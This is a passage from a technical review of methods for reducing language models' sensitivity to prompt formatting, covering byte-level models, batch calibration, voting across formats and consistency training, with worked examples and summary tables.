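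Patches have not made these models clearly more robust. When Altıntaş and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter BLT model, its average drop was 21 percent, the same as for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Bolmo 1B, one of the converted models, had a drop of 23 percent on noisy English text, worse than any of the 14 TokSuite models. This isn't a clean comparison, because Bolmo was trained differently and answered only 65 percent of the original English questions correctly. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that a model that learns where to divide the bytes has in effect learned a tokeniser, with similar weaknesses.

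*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted a Llama model into a byte-level one that learns its own boundaries, and the robustness score hardly changed, falling from 59.7 to 59.1. The converted model tended to place boundaries just before whitespace, which works on clean text but can fail when the spacing is wrong. A training penalty on such boundaries produced the lowest sensitivity to noise but reduced the robustness score to 56.9, so relying on spaces had apparently also helped the model.

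Results on general ability are mixed. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) trained two models with 350 million parameters on the same bytes in the same order, one with fixed-length patches and the other with a vocabulary of 8,000 BPE tokens. The byte model did better at manipulating characters, the BPE model did better on factual recall and two multiple-choice sets, and they tied on the other tasks. The paper also shows that such comparisons can easily mislead. The BPE model's loss on code was 0.600 bits per byte on matched stretches of text but 0.843 on stretches longer than it had trained on, which was enough to make the byte model look better.

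### Correcting the scores and averaging over formats

The remaining methods keep the tokeniser and try to make answers depend less on format. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on eight open models and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They varied the prompts' capitalisation, separators, spacing and option labels. For each task, they measured the spread, or the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten formats. The baseline was a prompt with two solved examples.

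| Method | Models with a significantly smaller spread, out of 8 | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | 6 | Higher |
| Averaging over formats | 4 | Lower |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | 1 | Much higher |

Batch calibration assumes that a format can make one answer more likely for every question. It takes the log-probability of each answer and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of questions. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" over "no" for four questions are 3, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, so the uncalibrated answer to all four is yes. Subtracting the average, 1.75, gives 1.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.25, so the calibrated answer is yes for the first two questions and no for the last two. If another format adds 1 to all four log-odds, the average also rises by 1 and the calibrated answers stay the same.

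In the same example, calibration introduces two mistakes if the right answer to all four questions is yes. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this kind of imbalance by making one answer correct for 90 percent of the questions. On average across models and tasks, calibration then ranked below the uncorrected baseline, although it had ranked above it on the original data.

Averaging runs the model on the same question in several formats and takes the mean of the answer probabilities. A single bad format can change the answer. If two formats give answer B a probability of 0.55 and answer C 0.45, while a third gives B 0.05 and C 0.95, the means are 0.38 for B and 0.62 for C, so averaging selects C even though a majority vote would select B.

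Seleznyov and colleagues tested majority voting across formats on ten of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two large models from 2025. Voting reduced the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, with almost no change in accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B had a spread of 16.1 points on the same tasks without voting, so the large models were already much more stable, though their spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting multiplies the computation needed by the number of formats.

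How the answers were scored mattered at least as much as some of these methods. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 16 points across formats when the software looked for an exact match in its written answers, but only 1.5 points when the software compared the probabilities of the listed answers. Hua and colleagues found written answers more stable, but they used a judge that accepted any correct wording, so exact matching probably caused much of the instability here.

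### Training on many formats

Format augmentation fine-tunes a model on the same examples in many formats. It improved accuracy more than the other methods in Seleznyov and colleagues' comparison, but it significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across formats for only one model and increased the spread for another. Accuracy fell below the baseline when the training examples came from a different dataset, so much of the gain probably came from training on the tasks themselves.

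Consistency training adds a direct penalty for disagreement. For one example in two formats, with predictions p₁ and p₂ and correct answer y, the loss is

L = CE(p₁, y) + CE(p₂, y) + β × JS(p₁, p₂)

CE is the usual loss on the correct answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ. This is the right target in principle, since it penalises differences between formats in the odds between answers, but it produced a larger spread and lower accuracy than format augmentation alone in every model that Seleznyov and colleagues tested.

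Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found a likely reason. They trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different tasks. In the two Llama models, the consistency penalty made predictions more consistent than any other method on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on the new tasks. The models had learned to be consistent on familiar material but not to ignore format in general.

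Simply training on many templates helped the smaller models more, especially when each batch used only one template. For Llama 3.2 1B, the worst template's score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.21 to 0.36. Putting all the templates for an example into one batch worked less well. The updates from different templates pushed 57 to 64 percent of the parameters in conflicting directions, and the gap between templates narrowed mainly because the best one got worse.

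Every method still left a large gap between the best and worst templates, up to 40 to 57 percent of performance. The templates also differed in how they worded the instructions, so this figure overstates the effect of spaces and punctuation alone.

### What each intervention removes

| Intervention | Sensitivity it removes or reduces | Sensitivity it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising whitespace | All differences between one space and a longer run of whitespace | Missing spaces, punctuation and wording |
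| Training on varied encodings | Part of the difference between encodings of the same text, and probably part of the prompt boundary problem | Preferences between different texts |
| Single-byte tokens | All ambiguity between encodings, and the prompt boundary problem | Preferences between formats, and answers that change with them |
| Byte patches | Ambiguity between encodings | The same preferences, and possibly errors where a patch is cut short |
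| Batch calibration | A format's constant push towards one answer | Effects that differ from question to question |
| Averaging or voting over formats | Part of the variation from one prompt format to another | Errors that most formats share |
| Training on many formats | Some of the loss with the worst formats, mainly in small models | A large gap between the best and worst formats |
| Consistency training | Disagreement between formats on familiar tasks | Most disagreement on new tasks |
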